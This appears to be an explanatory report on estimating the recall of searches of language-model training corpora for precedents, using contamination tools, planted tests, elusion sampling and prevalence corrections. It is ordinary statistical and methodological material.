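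PIQA is a doubtful case, though. Models answer it by judging which of two endings is more probable, so any text that shares words with the right ending may help. Singh and colleagues themselves question whether all such matches should count as contamination.

Many other results depend on similar choices. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), figures from two well-known searches, one of GPT-3's training data and one of the web corpus C4, cannot be compared directly because the searches used pieces of different lengths and prepared the text differently. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared exact search with a method in which language models judge web search results. Exact search was significantly less accurate on questions that people had labelled as contaminated or not.

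Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested the tools on deliberate rewordings. They had GPT-4 or a similar model rephrase questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, or translate them into Chinese. For each of three subjects, they gave the tools 100 pairs that matched a question with its rewording and 100 random pairs. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A score of 0 means the tool recognised none of the rewordings.

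| Tool | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ten-word sequences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English model | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Language model as judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

Unless there were many false positives, a score of 0.179 means the tool recognised about 10 of the 100 translations, and 0.111 means about 6 of the 100 rephrased questions. The multilingual model's failure on rephrased history questions shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for every subject, and found that 0.8 might suit algebra but would miss rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 would produce many false positives in algebra.

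The rephrasing program checked each new version with a tool such as the ten-word test and tried again if the tool recognised it. The zeros in the first row therefore show that such rewordings are easy to produce, but not how often they occur in ordinary text. The scores for the other tools may be too high for a real search, because each tool only had to judge a given pair, not find the rewording among billions of documents.

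Models learned the answers from the rewordings. Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% on MMLU before Yang and colleagues trained it on the rephrased questions and their answer options, and 85.9% afterwards. They went through the questions 16 times, far more often than a model would usually see a stray passage, but the result shows that a model can learn from text that a ten-word search would not find.

Newer embedding models probably do better, but rewording still causes trouble. The *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) describes a competition in which the submitted systems compared embeddings to find passages that language models had reworded. Every system missed the largest share of passages when the prompt had asked for the most complex rewording.

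### From test questions to ideas

Most copies of a test question keep much of its wording, but people can write about being curious without copying anyone. Exact search therefore probably finds far less than 92% of passages about being curious.

Deliberate rewordings of a test question also stay close to it, because they must keep the same facts and answer. The scene where the ship's computer goes back to the last line of a letter shares no facts with the sentence about curiosity. A tool that does well on rephrased questions might therefore still miss the scene.

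Contamination research also excludes texts that a search for precedents needs to count. Singh and colleagues argue that a text that merely resembles a test question may be useful training material and should not count as contamination. *IronLLM* excludes examples that are related to a test question but were written independently. A language model given instructions written for contamination would therefore reject many real precedents.

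Popular ideas can be easier to find than test questions. A question may occur only once in a corpus, in a form that the tool cannot match. If thousands of people have written about curious machines, some have probably used the words a researcher would try. Rare ideas lack this advantage, and they are the ones researchers are most likely to claim are absent. A miss rate from a contamination study can be too high or too low for a different search, so researchers have to estimate recall for the search they ran.

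### Text that nobody searched

Even a perfect tool finds only what is in the collection it searches. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched OLMo 2's training data for problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. For each of the 346 problems that were long enough, he searched for 15 words from the middle. He found them for 183 problems in the full training corpus, but for only 28 in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of filtered web text. Searching only the web text would have found about 15% of the matches. Most of the others were in data that the developers had chosen for its mathematics. Self-descriptions may similarly be concentrated in post-training data.

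Anand wanted to study Olmo 3. Its training data is public, but nobody had built an index for it, so he used the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2, as a proxy, as Šekrst did with Dolma. The difference between the two corpora affects the result, because Olmo 3's developers removed matches with MATH from the data for the later stages of training but not from the pretraining data.

Indexing a corpus takes computing time and disk space. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, covering DCLM-baseline, the older corpus The Pile and three Common Crawl web crawls from early 2025. The three crawls make up only about 3% of everything Common Crawl has collected. Developers filter such crawls before training, so a passage that occurs in one may never have reached a model. Indexes for soft matching are larger. Yoneda and colleagues' index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes up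 21.6 terabytes, so an index for Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would need about 90 terabytes.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, because the developers do not publish it. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) studied models on WinoGrande, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences. The training data of Gemma 2, Llama 2 and OPT was secret or unavailable, so they searched the corpora of two other model families for complete benchmark items. They found 22 items (1.7%) in the corpus they used for Llama 1, each appearing once, in an academic paper, and none in The Pile. They note that newer models could still have been exposed to the items during instruction training or learning from human feedback, but only the developer could check that.

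### Testing the model instead

If the training data is secret, the model itself may still contain traces of it. Several tests look for these traces by measuring how well the model predicts a text, since it should predict texts it was trained on better than others. For large language models the difference is often small, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that the scores of texts inside and outside the training data can become difficult to tell apart.

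If a model gives the published order of a benchmark's questions a higher probability than random orders, it has probably seen the benchmark file. According to *Excess Separability*, this test gives statistically valid evidence, but it cannot detect questions that the model saw one at a time or reworded.

Finding no sign that a model has trained on a text is weak evidence that it has not. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, therefore designed a test that looks for positive evidence of absence. It needs the dataset in question and a reference model that has certainly not trained on it, for instance because the model is older. The test works as follows:

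1. Score each document by how much its least predictable words surprise the target model, and do the same with the reference model. Two models that have never seen the documents tend to rank them in a similar order of difficulty.
2. Train a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also teaching it to imitate the target.
3. Compare the target's ranking with those of the reference and the trained copy. If it agrees significantly more with the reference, conclude that the target did not train on the dataset.

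They tried the test on eight datasets with four Pythia models, none of which had trained on any of the datasets. All 32 p-values were 0.0002 or lower, so the test correctly ruled out training every time. They then trained one of the models further on part of each dataset. For those parts, the p-values were between 0.11 and 1, so the test never wrongly ruled out training. For the parts they held back, it correctly ruled out training in seven of eight cases.

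The results depended on the size of the reference model, which had one billion parameters in the main test of the further-trained model. With a reference of either 70 million or 160 million parameters, the test gave p-values below 0.05 for three of the four datasets that the model had trained on, so in six of eight cases it would have wrongly indicated that the model had not trained on the dataset. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the reference must be large enough, but an auditor of a closed model may have trouble knowing how large that is.

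The test also assumes that a model was trained on either all of a dataset or none of it. It could help establish that a closed model was never trained on a particular archive, which would narrow the gap in coverage. But the test requires the text of a passage, so a researcher can't use it on a precedent that the search missed.

Another common approach is to give a model the first part of a text and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Anand tried this on seven models with the MATH-500 problems and with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of the AIME problems were too recent for the models to have seen. When he gave the models the first 80% of a problem, they completed 8.6% of the recent ones exactly. Many of those end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. With 60% or less of the problem, there were no exact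 completions.

The test also misses exposure. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly, according to earlier research. A model made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another model's answers completed only 2.6%. The further training may have removed the model's ability to recite the problems but not what it had learned from them, although Anand does not consider this proven.

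The results for Olmo 3 point the same way. With a looser criterion that allowed small differences, the test flagged 1 of the 28 problems with a match in DCLM-baseline, and 16 of the 163 with no match in either corpus. The test was no more likely to flag problems that the model had probably seen than the rest, though 28 is a small number and the corpus is a proxy for the training data. Anand recommends treating a negative result as "weak evidence".

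Completion tests also measure recitation, but a model can learn a way of talking about itself from many passages without being able to recite any of them. Questions about events after the cutoff could expose leaks in models trained on old text, because only later text could supply the answers. A model's description of its own curiosity contains no detail that would similarly identify the kind of source it came from.

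## Can recall be measured by planting known examples?

To estimate how much a corpus search misses, a researcher can run a *planted test*, which means adding some precedents to the corpus, running the search, and counting how many of them it finds. The result is definite for the added passages because the researcher knows where each one is. It is harder to tell whether the search does as well on precedents that were already in the corpus.

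### How to run the test

Suppose the search is for passages in which a machine describes its own curiosity. The test could go like this:

1. Write down what counts as a precedent, with some borderline cases, before anyone produces an example.
2. Write or collect examples that differ in wording, language, genre and length.
3. Insert them into a copy of the corpus with plausible sources and dates, and hide the list of their positions from the people who will run the search.
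4. Run the whole search, including the step in which people or models judge the results.
5. Divide the number of planted passages that the judges accepted by the number planted.

If anyone is going to train a model on the copy, the planted passages have to come out again first.

Some of the planted passages should be single sentences in the middle of documents about something else. Someone writing an example will probably write a whole page on the subject, but models also learn from fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English training documents, a few of which contained snippets of French.

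The size of the collection also matters. A planted passage might rank among the top hundred results in a sample of a million documents but far lower among 2.5 billion, because many more documents could score above it. The researcher should plant the passages in the full corpus, or score them separately and work out where they would have ranked. Scoring them separately takes little compute, but it can give the wrong answer for an embedding search that skips some clusters of the corpus.

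Checking only whether the tool returned the planted passages saves time but doesn't measure the judges' mistakes. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing search tools on collections of very similar documents, uses a language model to reject flawed test material in two stages. Eight researchers checked the model's verdicts on 240 items from each stage. It had rejected 69 of the 77 items they considered flawed in one stage (89.6%) and 61 of 73 in the other (83.6%).

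Even these figures may be too high, because half of the items in each check were ones the model had rejected. Suppose that in normal use it rejects one item in ten. Out of 1,000 items, it would reject 100, about 58 of them flawed, and pass 900, about 60 of them flawed. Its recall in the first stage would then be about 49%.

Planted passages can also make human judges too alert. A judge who sees a precedent on every page will read more carefully than one who has read 5,000 passages without seeing any, so planted passages should be a small share of what judges read.

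### A worked example

Suppose a team plants 300 passages and the judges accept 270 of them. The estimated recall is 90%, but another 300 passages of the same kinds would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.017

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 86.6% to 93.4%. This formula becomes unreliable when recall is close to 100%. A better formula, the Wilson interval, gives 86% to 93%.

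The interval accounts only for chance variation in which passages the writers produced, and it assumes that the passages are independent. If the 300 consist of 100 passages in three versions each, a search that misses one version will often miss the other two, so the interval should be wider.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. A *stratum* is a part of the corpus, or a kind of precedent, within which recall is roughly the same. Suppose the 300 passages belong to four strata:

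| Kind of passage | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 150 | 149 | 99% | 96–99.9% |
| Rewording | 80 | 79 | 99% | 93–99.8% |
| Translation | 40 | 39 | 98% | 87–99.6% |
| Fictional scene | 30 | 3 | 10% | 3–26% |

The search almost never finds fictional scenes. Its recall is 90% overall only because the team made just a tenth of the passages fictional. To estimate recall for the real precedents, the team would have to weight each stratum by its share of them. If 60% of the real precedents are fictional scenes, recall is

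0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.99 ≈ 0.46

This is far below the interval of 86% to 93%. The team usually cannot know the right weights, because it would need to know what precedents the corpus contains.

### Planted faults and known papers

Programmers have used a similar method for decades. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding deliberate faults to a program before giving it to testers who did not know which faults were deliberate. Suppose the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults, along with 40 faults that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the testers have found about 80% of the real faults too. The program started with about 40 / 0.8 = 50 real faults, of which the testers missed about 10.

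If the testers have found no real faults, this calculation gives zero whatever their recall was. In that case, it works better for them to continue until they have found every planted fault. Suppose they still find no real ones. If the program did contain one real fault, exactly as hard to find as the planted ones, it would be equally likely to come at any point in the order. With 19 planted faults, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it would come after all of them and the testers would miss it. Someone reading down a ranked list of search results could similarly continue until the last planted passage appeared.

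Both calculations depend on the planted faults being as hard to find as the real ones. A programmer can plant a wrong sign in a minute, but some real faults appear only when two parts of a program happen to run at the same time.

Medical literature reviewers run a related check, using papers they already know. *Modular literature review* (Koivu, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes a review of trials of ways to prevent low birth weight. While preparing the search, the team listed papers that it ought to find. Later they ran additional searches in six other sources, such as Google Scholar, on 29 questions that they thought the original search might have covered badly, mostly for lack of established terms.

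These produced 25 records. Fifteen did not meet the criteria for the review, and six were already in the collection or in the reference lists of papers in it. The other four were probably misses. A reader had wrongly rejected one based on its title and abstract. Two others left out information that the search or the readers relied on, such as whether the trial had a control group. The researchers found no explanation for the fourth.

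The researchers also asked 51 experts for missing papers, and the review already included every paper the experts suggested. The researchers concluded that their coverage was adequate, and did not calculate recall. Four misses is few compared with the 365 papers in the review, but it is a minimum, because the researchers looked only at the top results of each additional search. The experts were also more likely to remember well-known papers, which are the easiest to find.

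### What developers of pretraining filters have measured

Developers who filter pretraining data face the same problem, because a filter has to find unwanted text before it can remove it. Several have measured recall since 2025, usually on labeled documents they had set aside. For a filter that scores each document separately, this is equivalent to planting those documents in the corpus. The table shows four of these results.

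| Subject | Source of the test documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Random sample of the corpus, with labels from a language model | 99% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | Papers chosen by experts, and rewritten versions of them | 98.0% |
| Web programming | Pages from 30 websites that people had checked | 94.9% |
| Mathematics | Pages from 42 websites that people had checked | 98.0% |

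The medical figure comes from Glarou and Jaggi, whose classifier found 85% of the medical documents at the more balanced threshold. It found only 51% at a stricter threshold, which they used to pick documents that were almost certainly medical.

Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label 50,000 random documents, taking the majority of five votes on each. Its labels had an F1 score of 0.89 against their own on 300 documents. A model that finds 89% of the medical documents, with 89% precision, would get this score. If the classifier finds 99% of the medical documents that the labelling model found, its recall for all medical documents could be as low as 88%, because it might miss everything the labelling model missed. It probably misses much of that, since it learned from the same model's labels.

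Using random documents avoids the question of whether planted examples resemble real ones, but it works only for common subjects. If one document in ten million contained a precedent, a sample of 50,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one.

The biology figure comes from *Deep Ignorance*. A language model compiled a blocklist of 6,178 terms from 15,231 papers, and the developers then tested it on other papers. Almost all the labelled documents were scientific papers, so the developers had a model rewrite them as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The blocklist caught 98.02% of the papers and rewritten versions, but about 42% of the documents it flagged in this test were harmless.

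When the developers added web documents to the test, recall rose slightly to 98.21%. They had taken these documents from those the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to catch them again, and the rise is not evidence that it works well on web text. The numbers fit this explanation. If the blocklist caught 98.02% of the 9,782 papers and rewritten versions, and all 1,027 relevant web documents, its recall would be 98.21%.

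The list was also used for an easier task than searching for precedents of machine curiosity. It contains terms such as "filoviruses" and "oncolysis", which are hard to avoid in a lecture on the subject, whereas a story about a curious machine can be written without any special vocabulary.

*Essential-Web v1.0* reports the two website figures. Its web programming filter kept only 4.8% of the whole collection and its mathematics filter only 0.5%, so neither achieved high recall by keeping almost everything. But the pages used to measure recall come from a few dozen websites devoted to these subjects, so the results may be a poor guide to recall on pages that mention them in passing. The 330,934 web programming pages come from only 30 sites, so they are closer to 30 independent trials than to 330,934.

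Tice and colleagues wrote their AI blocklist with their 230 test documents in mind, so the list has no comparable recall figure. If the finished list caught every one of 230 new documents, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.3% on the share it misses.

### Are planted examples too easy to find?

The main objection to planted tests is that people can plant only what they can imagine. The designers of a search choose its keywords, instructions and threshold with certain examples in mind, and are likely to plant similar ones. If a language model writes the examples, they may also be cleaner and more direct than ordinary web text. Real precedents could be much harder to find than the planted ones.

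Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, may have run into this problem. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic's models. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It wrote harmful documents by answering questions about these weapons, and harmless ones by answering ordinary questions about chemistry and biology.

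Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was the best of their six classifiers on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that they had trained for the task scored 0.94. They then filtered real pretraining data and trained new models on it. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, accuracy was slightly higher than for models trained on unfiltered data.

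Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents may have differed from the synthetic ones, or that written instructions may not capture what makes a document harmful. Either explanation would mean that the test on synthetic documents gave a misleading ranking. The evidence is limited, because they inferred the quality of the filters from small differences in the models' scores. But the classifier that did best on the test was also the model that wrote the synthetic documents, which is suspicious.

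They also read samples of the documents the filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show what the filter missed.

A team can reduce the problem by hiring several blind authors, who know the definition of a precedent but not the search terms, the judges' instructions or any examples. They could include novelists and people who write in other languages. Blind authors can't copy the designers' wording, but they can still share the designers' assumptions. For example, many people asked to write a machine describing its curiosity would probably begin with "I am curious".

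#### Examples that nobody planted

Another way is to test the search on real passages found by a different route. For example, a literary scholar could list stories about thinking machines. Exact search is very good at checking whether a known text is in an indexed corpus, so the researcher could look up a distinctive sentence from each story, then count how many of the stories in the corpus also turn up in the search for ideas. This measures recall on text that nobody wrote for the test. But the scholar is likely to list famous stories, which may be easier to find than obscure ones because the corpus contains many copies and discussions of them.

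Researchers have already found natural rewordings of test questions. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the passages most similar to each benchmark question, then had a language model judge whether any of them was the same question. In the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, they found 79 rewordings of questions in its test set. One test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training set asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The longest run of words the two questions share is "How many".

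Such pairs would be a good test of a keyword search but a poor test of an embedding search, because embeddings found them and the set leaves out any that embeddings cannot find. *Deep Ignorance* has the same problem with its web documents, which had to pass the blocklist before they could be used to test it.

#### Writers who try to beat the search

A third option is to ask the writers to try to get precedents past the search. Similarly, in the 2026 proposal to pretrain a model without any mention of consciousness, an independent tester would try to sneak mentions into the data. The two proposers expect data preparation to cost about $30,000 for a first dataset and about $1 million for a trillion-parameter model.

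The plan does not say how many mentions the tester should try to insert or how many the filter must catch. Without those numbers, the test would produce a list of gaps in the filter rather than a recall figure. The proposers have also not decided what counts as a mention, and ask, for instance, how to treat a biology textbook that describes how organisms react to negative stimuli. If the tester inserted such a passage, the two sides could disagree about whether the filter had failed.

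Finding examples the filter misses is still useful, because the designers can use them to improve the filter. But once they have changed it to catch those examples, its score on them no longer measures recall, and the designers need new examples from a new tester.

A hostile writer can also make a search look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues kept only rewordings that escaped tools like the ten-word test, so the test found none of them, but some naturally occurring rewordings do share ten words with the original. Recall on real precedents may lie between the figures for cooperative and hostile writers, though the corpus could contain a kind of precedent that neither thought of.

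#### Reporting the worst stratum

The team in the worked example does not know how many real precedents are fictional scenes, but it can still report its lowest recall in any stratum, 10%. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall in each stratum, so it is at least 10% whatever the mixture, provided the planted passages in each stratum are as hard to find as the real ones. This is a much weaker claim than 90%, and it would give the team a good reason to improve its search for fiction.

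*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) follows a similar principle in a study of rules for detecting computer attacks. It checked by hand how often an automatic classifier had missed changes of a certain type, and estimated overall recall from the miss rates in several groups, which ranged from 73 to 5,861 changes. It reports an interval for each group because a single interval "would imply more precision than the design supports".

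Each stratum needs enough planted passages. If the search finds all 30 passages planted in a stratum, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share it misses there. The search would have to find all of about 300 such passages to lower the bound to 1%.

With many strata, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose true recall is 90% in each of ten strata, and the team plants 30 passages in each. There is a 53% chance that the search will find 24 or fewer (80% or less) in at least one stratum. The team can plant a new batch in the worst stratum to check whether its low figure was due to chance.

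If the team's list omits a kind of precedent, the team plants no passages of that kind and cannot measure its recall this way. The worst recall reported for any stratum therefore excludes that kind, even if the search never finds it.

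## What can a random sample of the unretrieved text establish?

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports an experiment on how well two lawyers could search the evidence from a large corporate lawsuit they had defended. The evidence consisted of just under 40,000 documents, and IBM's STAIRS program could search their full text. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each subject, and paralegals revised each search until a lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level. Blair and Maron estimated that the average recall over 40 searches was 20%.

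The lawyers had judged the searches by the documents they retrieved, 79% of which were relevant. The documents they missed used other words. People who were critical of an accident called it an "accident", while those who might have been to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The searchers had used three key terms for one subject, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. For another subject, Blair and Maron traced the names of a piece of equipment from "trap correction" to "wire warp", "Roman circle method" and "air truck", and stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

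To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to sample documents that the searches had not returned. For most subjects, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few relevant ones. They sampled from places where they expected to find more, and *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how they chose these places. If the lawyers' query required four terms, Blair and Maron looked at documents that contained some of the four but not all, which gave 14 groups. They drew random samples from the groups and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that these documents came from outside their search results.

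Blair and Maron did not look everywhere, so they could have overlooked relevant documents, and 20% is the most that average recall could have been, apart from sampling error. This strengthens their conclusion that the lawyers had missed a lot. But a careless search for missed documents also makes the original search look better than it was. As Blair puts it, "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations". Someone who claims that a corpus contains no precedents needs an upper limit on how many the search could have missed.

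### The elusion test

*Elusion* is the share of the documents a search did not retrieve that are precedents. To estimate it, researchers read a random sample of those documents. Unlike a planted test, the sample can reveal a kind of precedent that nobody had thought of.

Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, introduced the measure to lawyers as a quality check like those that manufacturers use. The lawyers choose the highest elusion they will tolerate, p, and the risk they accept of being wrong, α. They then read

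n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

documents, and the search passes only if none of them is relevant. With p at 2% and α at 2%, n is 194. With α at 5% and a small p, the formula becomes the rule of three. Courts sometimes order such tests. According to a ruling published by FindLaw, an order of January 2023 required the company Deal Genius to read a sample of the documents that its search terms had not matched.

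Reading only the retrieved documents cannot replace this test, however many of them people read. A search could return exactly the same documents from two corpora, one with a thousand precedents among the unretrieved documents and the other with none, and a person who read only the results could not tell the corpora apart. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the retrieved documents alone cannot support any useful limit on what a search missed.

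Low elusion can also be misleading when relevant documents are rare. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives the example of a review that labels every document irrelevant. If 1% of the collection is relevant, this review finds nothing but has an elusion of only 1%. At a prevalence of one in ten million, a search that misses every precedent has an elusion of 0.00001%. Researchers should therefore multiply elusion by the number of unretrieved documents and report how many precedents could remain.

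The estimate also depends on how accurately people judge the documents. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing a sample of the unretrieved documents with samples of those that reviewers accepted and rejected, and giving the mixture to a reader who does not know which group each document came from. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can lead to an overestimate of recall, because reviewers also make mistakes on the documents they read. In a search for precedents, the sampled population should therefore include the passages that the tool returned and the judges rejected. If the search found no precedents, planting a few in the mixture would show whether the readers recognise them.

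### How many documents would someone have to read?

Lawyers can often tolerate an elusion of 1% or so, but in ten billion unretrieved documents that would be 100 million precedents. The table shows how many precedents could remain among ten billion unretrieved documents, at 95% confidence, if a random sample of them contained none.

| Documents read | Precedents that could remain |
|---|---|
| 2,399 | 12.5 million |
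| 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3,000 |
| 120 million | 250 |

Models can learn some things from about 250 examples. To rule out that many precedents, the readers would need to check about 120 million documents. At a minute each, this would take a thousand people a year of full-time work.

Choosing documents more cleverly does not remove this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit that can rule out m missed items when there are none, and that remains valid wherever the missed items might be, must read on average a number of unretrieved documents roughly proportional to their total divided by m. This holds even if the auditor chooses each document based on the earlier ones and also reads everything the search returned. A plain random sample is therefore within a constant factor of the most efficient such audit.

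Estimating recall from a random sample is just as hard. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. At a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many. A corpus with only 250 precedents has too few for such a sample.

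### Reading more where precedents are likely

If a classifier has scored the unretrieved documents, researchers can read a larger share of those with high scores and correct for the imbalance by counting each precedent in the sample as 1/p precedents, where p is its document's chance of being drawn. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this method for estimating how much rare, rule-breaking content people see on a platform.

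Suppose researchers read 100,000 of the 10 million highest-scoring documents, or one in 100, and a million of the other 9.99 billion, or about one in 10,000. Three precedents in the high-scoring sample would add 300 to the estimate, but a single precedent in the other sample would add about 10,000. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but in any one of them it may depend almost entirely on whether the sample includes one unusual document.

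If neither sample contains a precedent, the low-scoring documents could still hold up to about 30,000. A plain sample of a million documents gives the same limit, so the classifier has not helped. It helps only if the researchers know what share of the precedents would get high scores.

A planted test can provide an estimate of that share. If 90% of unretrieved precedents are among the 10 million highest-scoring documents, and the readers see one in 100 of those, each precedent has a 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 chance of being in the sample. The limit m then follows from

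(1 − 0.009)^m = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 330. The 100,000 documents now rule out more than about 330 precedents, and reading about 132,000 would rule out 250. This is roughly 900 times less reading than a plain sample requires.

But this saving depends on the 90% being right. If the classifier gives high scores to only 10% of the real precedents, the same empty sample is consistent with about 3,000 of them. The share could easily vary this much between kinds of precedent, as recall did in the planted-test example. The share must also apply to precedents that the original search missed, and a classifier that resembles the search will probably give many of these low scores.

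*When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) extends this idea with a method that updates each document's chance of being drawn as reviewers label more documents. The method gives an unbiased estimate of the number of relevant documents that remain. It saves the most work when reviewers find relevant documents it can learn from, and it has little information to use if they find none.

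### Letting a model read everything

Researchers could instead have a language model judge every document and then correct for its mistakes. The correction requires the model's *sensitivity*, the share of precedents it correctly identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of other documents it correctly rejects.

Write π for the true prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The model flags Se × π of the documents correctly and (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) wrongly, so the share it flags altogether is

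p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is now standard in epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges.

A random sample works well when the thing being estimated is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged 26.1% of "skills", add-on packages for AI agents, as having security vulnerabilities. On 200 skills that the researchers had checked, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates changes the estimate only to 26.5%, because the classifier missed about as many vulnerable skills as it wrongly flagged safe ones.

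The result is very different for rare precedents. Suppose that 250 of ten billion documents contain a precedent, and that a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would flag 225 precedents and about 10 million other documents. To subtract the false positives, the researchers have to know the false positive rate almost exactly. Suppose they test the model on 100,000 documents without precedents and it flags 110 instead of the expected 100, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would then estimate the specificity at 99.89%, and the formula would give about minus 1.1 million precedents.

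With the same model, the uncorrected figure is too high when prevalence is below about 1%, because false positives outnumber misses, and too low when prevalence is above that. In a typical search for precedents, prevalence is far below 1%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, found the correction useless for the full set of reports because only about one in a thousand was relevant. It applied the formula only to reports that an initial search had returned, 78% of which were relevant. This gives a sound count of the relevant reports among the search results, but not of those the search missed.

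The formula also fails when the model flags nothing. If p is zero and specificity is 100%, the estimate is zero whether the model finds 90% of precedents or 2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied language models as checkers of AI agents that handle transactions, encountered this problem when a judge reported no defects in one category. It concluded that such a result cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when sensitivity is low, the denominator Se + Sp − 1 is close to zero, so small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the result.

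That paper also considers a method called PPI++, which starts with the share of positives in a random sample that people have labelled. It then adjusts this figure by a multiple of the difference between the share of all documents that the model flags and the share it flags in the sample. If people found no precedents in the sample, the sample gives no evidence that the model's flags are related to precedents. The best multiple is then zero, and the researchers have only an ordinary random sample with no precedents in it.

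A better plan is to have people check every document the model flags. This removes the false positives, so specificity no longer affects the count. Checking 10 million flagged documents is too much work for people, but a second, more careful model could reduce the number, though it would wrongly reject some real precedents. The researchers would still need to know how many precedents the two models had rejected. A random sample of the rejected documents has the same problem the table shows, because there are nearly ten billion of them. Sensitivity therefore has to be estimated from a planted test or from precedents found by another route.

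### When to stop searching

Lawyers with too many documents to read often use a classifier to choose the next batch, then label that batch, retrain the classifier on the labels, and repeat. They call this *technology-assisted review*. Researchers have studied in detail how to decide when to stop, and the same question arises in a search for precedents that improves in rounds.

An early custom was to read a random sample of 2,399 unreviewed documents. The number comes from a standard formula for estimating any percentage to within 2 points at 95% confidence:

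1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

Calculators give slightly different sample sizes for a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is a share of all documents, not of the relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack illustrate this with the roughly 2% of Canadians who believe that the earth is flat. The formula gives an estimate of 760,000 believers, plus or minus 760,000. Exact methods give a better interval once the sample is drawn, but the sample is still too small to estimate rare things well. Some reviewers stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found, however large the collection is. Yang, Lewis and Frieder describe this rule as part of "an odd fixation".

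Repeating the test until it passes causes a different problem, because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. Roitblat advised lawyers who found a relevant document in their sample to improve the search and draw a new sample, until a sample contained none. Suppose the improvements don't work and elusion stays at 2%, the level the test is meant to rule out. A sample of 200 documents then has just under a 2% chance of containing no relevant documents. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such sample rises to about 16%. Roitblat mentions the extra error in a footnote, calls it small and suggests raising the confidence level to allow for it.

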